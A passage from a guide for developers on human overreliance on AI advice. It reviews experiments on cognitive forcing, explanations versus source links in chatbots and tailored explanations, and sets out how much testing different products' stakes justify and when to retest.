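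Everyone who received the AI's suggestion could also see an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether forcing people to think works better than removing the explanation. Even when forced to think, people found the right ingredient in only 27% of the cases where the AI was wrong, while people without AI found it in 49% of the same cases.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing can make people defer to AI more in some settings. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which offering explanations on request did not significantly reduce overreliance across types of explanation. Offering them on request also leaves the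 choice to users who may prefer not to know, like Chan's loan officers.

Asking users for their own judgment first has similarly weak support. Xu and colleagues recommend it for doctors, but in their experiment the order made no difference to final accuracy.

Developers can also ask users questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review writing plans and drafts by GPT-4o, some with planted errors. The researchers tested one prompt to identify the plan's assumptions and another to consider what would happen if a step changed. People accepted faulty work significantly less often with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt, even though they rated the what-if prompt as more helpful. Neither prompt significantly changed how often people accepted faulty work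 compared with no prompt, so the result doesn't establish that adding one helps.

The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. People with the assumptions prompt had the highest average accuracy, but a regression in the same paper puts them lowest, with less than half the odds of an accurate review compared with people given no prompt. The regression also reverses the order of the easy and hard tasks, which suggests that the researchers may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate reviews. If so, the regression also favours the prompt.

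A developer could also let users edit the reasoning. In *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 16 people edited a model's reasoning trace, laid out as a tree, before the model answered. They reported feeling more in control and more confident in their decisions, but the study didn't measure whether the decisions were better.

Forcing also annoys people. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate the extra effort and ordinary consumers to abandon products that require it. The mole app's developer should therefore count how many people give up before seeing the label, since those people may not see a doctor either.

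### Making mistakes easier to see

Changing what the explanation contains may work better than slowing the user down. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that presented the same route in several forms. Turn-by-turn directions didn't reduce overreliance, because checking them took as much work as solving the maze. A highlighted route that visibly crossed a wall did reduce it, and changing the highlight's colour at the wall reduced it further.

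Hiding part of an explanation is another way to make people engage with it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting text. But *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that people resisted wrong answers better with a partial solution than with no explanation, and best with a complete solution. A developer should therefore compare a partial explanation with the full one before hiding anything.

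The most useful evidence about chatbots comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 people each received eight difficult factual questions, with answers from an imaginary chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

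| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

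The better design depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Compared with showing sources alone, adding an explanation gained 6.5 points when the chatbot's answer was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, adding an explanation helps only when the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, showing both would do better unless errors on wrong answers were at least about 6.7 times as harmful as errors on right ones.

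Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when sources were available but not clicked. People who click may be more careful, so this difference doesn't show how much clicking helped. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a product can't guarantee.

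Visible contradictions also seemed to make people less likely to accept wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, a developer who uses a second model to polish explanations could remove a useful warning. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies, but advise testing any such change with users before release.

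### Different versions for experts and lay people

Xu and colleagues recommend different explanations for different users. They would show lay people the AI's uncertainty, or similar cases instead of a persuasive text. They would give doctors a short rationale for routine cases and more evidence when the doctors disagree with the AI.

The evidence for these versions is thin. For lay people, showing similar cases breaks even at a cost ratio of about 4.8, compared with 3.7 for the written explanation. This makes similar cases a little safer, but with roughly half the benefit, and the difference could be due to chance. Showing probabilities did not visibly protect the medical students in Khanna's study from wrong explanations. Two-sided explanations are another option for lay users, though their benefit is also uncertain.

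Choosing an explanation by a user's personality is riskier still, because a developer could easily give people the wrong one. Cau and Spano combined data from two experiments, on loans and job applications, and examined cases where the AI was both wrong and unsure. Among people who enjoy analytical thinking less, 28% copied the AI when they saw its general rules and 11% when they saw a list of factors for the case. Among those who enjoy it more, the figures were 17% and 24%, respectively. But these results rest on 133 decisions, and the paper's regression table implies rates above 60% for every group in the hiring task. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people who enjoy thinking benefited most from the designs meant to prevent overreliance.

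A developer usually knows more about a user's job than about their personality. A hospital, for example, can show staff and patients different versions of the explanation, and test each version on the people who will use it.

### How much testing the stakes justify

The developer should consider how many people use the product, as well as how bad a mistake would be and how soon users would notice it. If an explanation causes one extra mistake in every 10,000 uses, it will cause 100 extra mistakes a day in a product used a million times a day.

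| Product | Likely harm from a bad explanation | Suitable test | What to do until the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music service | A few wasted minutes | Read 50 explanations for false claims, then compare random groups of listeners | Show the explanation |
| Writing assistant | An error the writer may miss | Show the explanation to a random half of users, and have editors check a sample of accepted changes | Show it only to that half |
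| Scoring tool for loan officers | An applicant wrongly goes without a loan | A randomised experiment with loan officers that includes wrong scores and measures fairness | Withhold it from officers, unless the law requires it |
| Mole app | An untreated cancer | A check on past cases, a randomised experiment with lay people, then a supervised trial | Withhold it |

For the riskier products, the developer should first have colleagues mark visible flaws in past cases, which is the cheapest test. Passing it isn't enough to approve an explanation for medical use, because colleagues looking for flaws are more alert than users at home. Only an explanation that also passes the randomised experiment should go to a trial with real patients.

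A general chatbot fits more than one row of the table. Its developer could sort questions by topic, then apply the music service's standard to film suggestions and test explanations of medical, legal and financial answers much more strictly.

Developers of specialist tools may never find enough participants to show that any harm from an explanation falls within a narrow margin. A company that can recruit only 60 radiologists shouldn't widen the margin until the explanation passes. It can either show the model's advice without an explanation, or choose an explanation that radiologists can check against the scan in seconds and tell hospitals how large a harm the test could have missed.

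### When the law requires an explanation that tests badly

If a bank has to explain a refusal and its explanation tests badly, it should test other accurate wordings against the shortest one that meets the legal requirement. For example, it could compare "length of residence" with "you have lived at your address for less than a year". The bank shouldn't give a false reason just because it is clearer than the true one.

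The bank should also check who has to receive the explanation and when. Having to give applicants reasons after a refusal doesn't by itself require the bank to show the loan officer the same text before the decision. If the officer must also be able to interpret the score, the bank could test whether training the officer, or delaying the reasons until the officer has recorded an initial view, works better than showing them immediately. If every accurate version still misleads people, the bank should consider a simpler scoring model or a different way of making the decision.

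### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular model, explanation and group of users. The developer can save money by working out which of these has changed.

If only the AI's accuracy has changed, the developer can start by recalculating the net gain and the break-even cost ratio. At 70% accuracy, Xu's figures give a net gain of 1.4 points instead of 2.9, and the ratio falls from 3.7 to 1.7. At 95%, the gain is 4.2 points and the ratio is 14. These forecasts assume that people react to right and wrong advice as before. A large improvement in accuracy still calls for a new test, because users who rarely see a mistake may stop checking.

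A new model may also write different explanations. It might sound more confident, or make fewer visible errors when it is wrong, removing clues that users relied on. The developer should keep a fixed set of past cases, run each new version on them, and have colleagues mark the flaws without knowing which outputs are right. If the flaws or the tone have changed noticeably, people need to test the new version. Developers who use another company's model should ask for notice of updates, since an update can change the explanations even when the team hasn't touched the product.

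An explanation needs a new test with each new user group, even if the software is the same. An explanation that worked for doctors may mislead patients, and translation can turn a tentative phrase into a definite one. It also needs a new test when the product moves to a new task, or when a change in the law or in the consequences of a mistake alters what counts as a good decision.

Some changes happen too slowly for anyone to notice, so after launch the developer can keep showing the advice without the explanation to a small random group, perhaps 5% of users, and compare their decisions with everyone else's every few months. Where the law entitles every user to an explanation, that group can receive the shortest explanation that complies.
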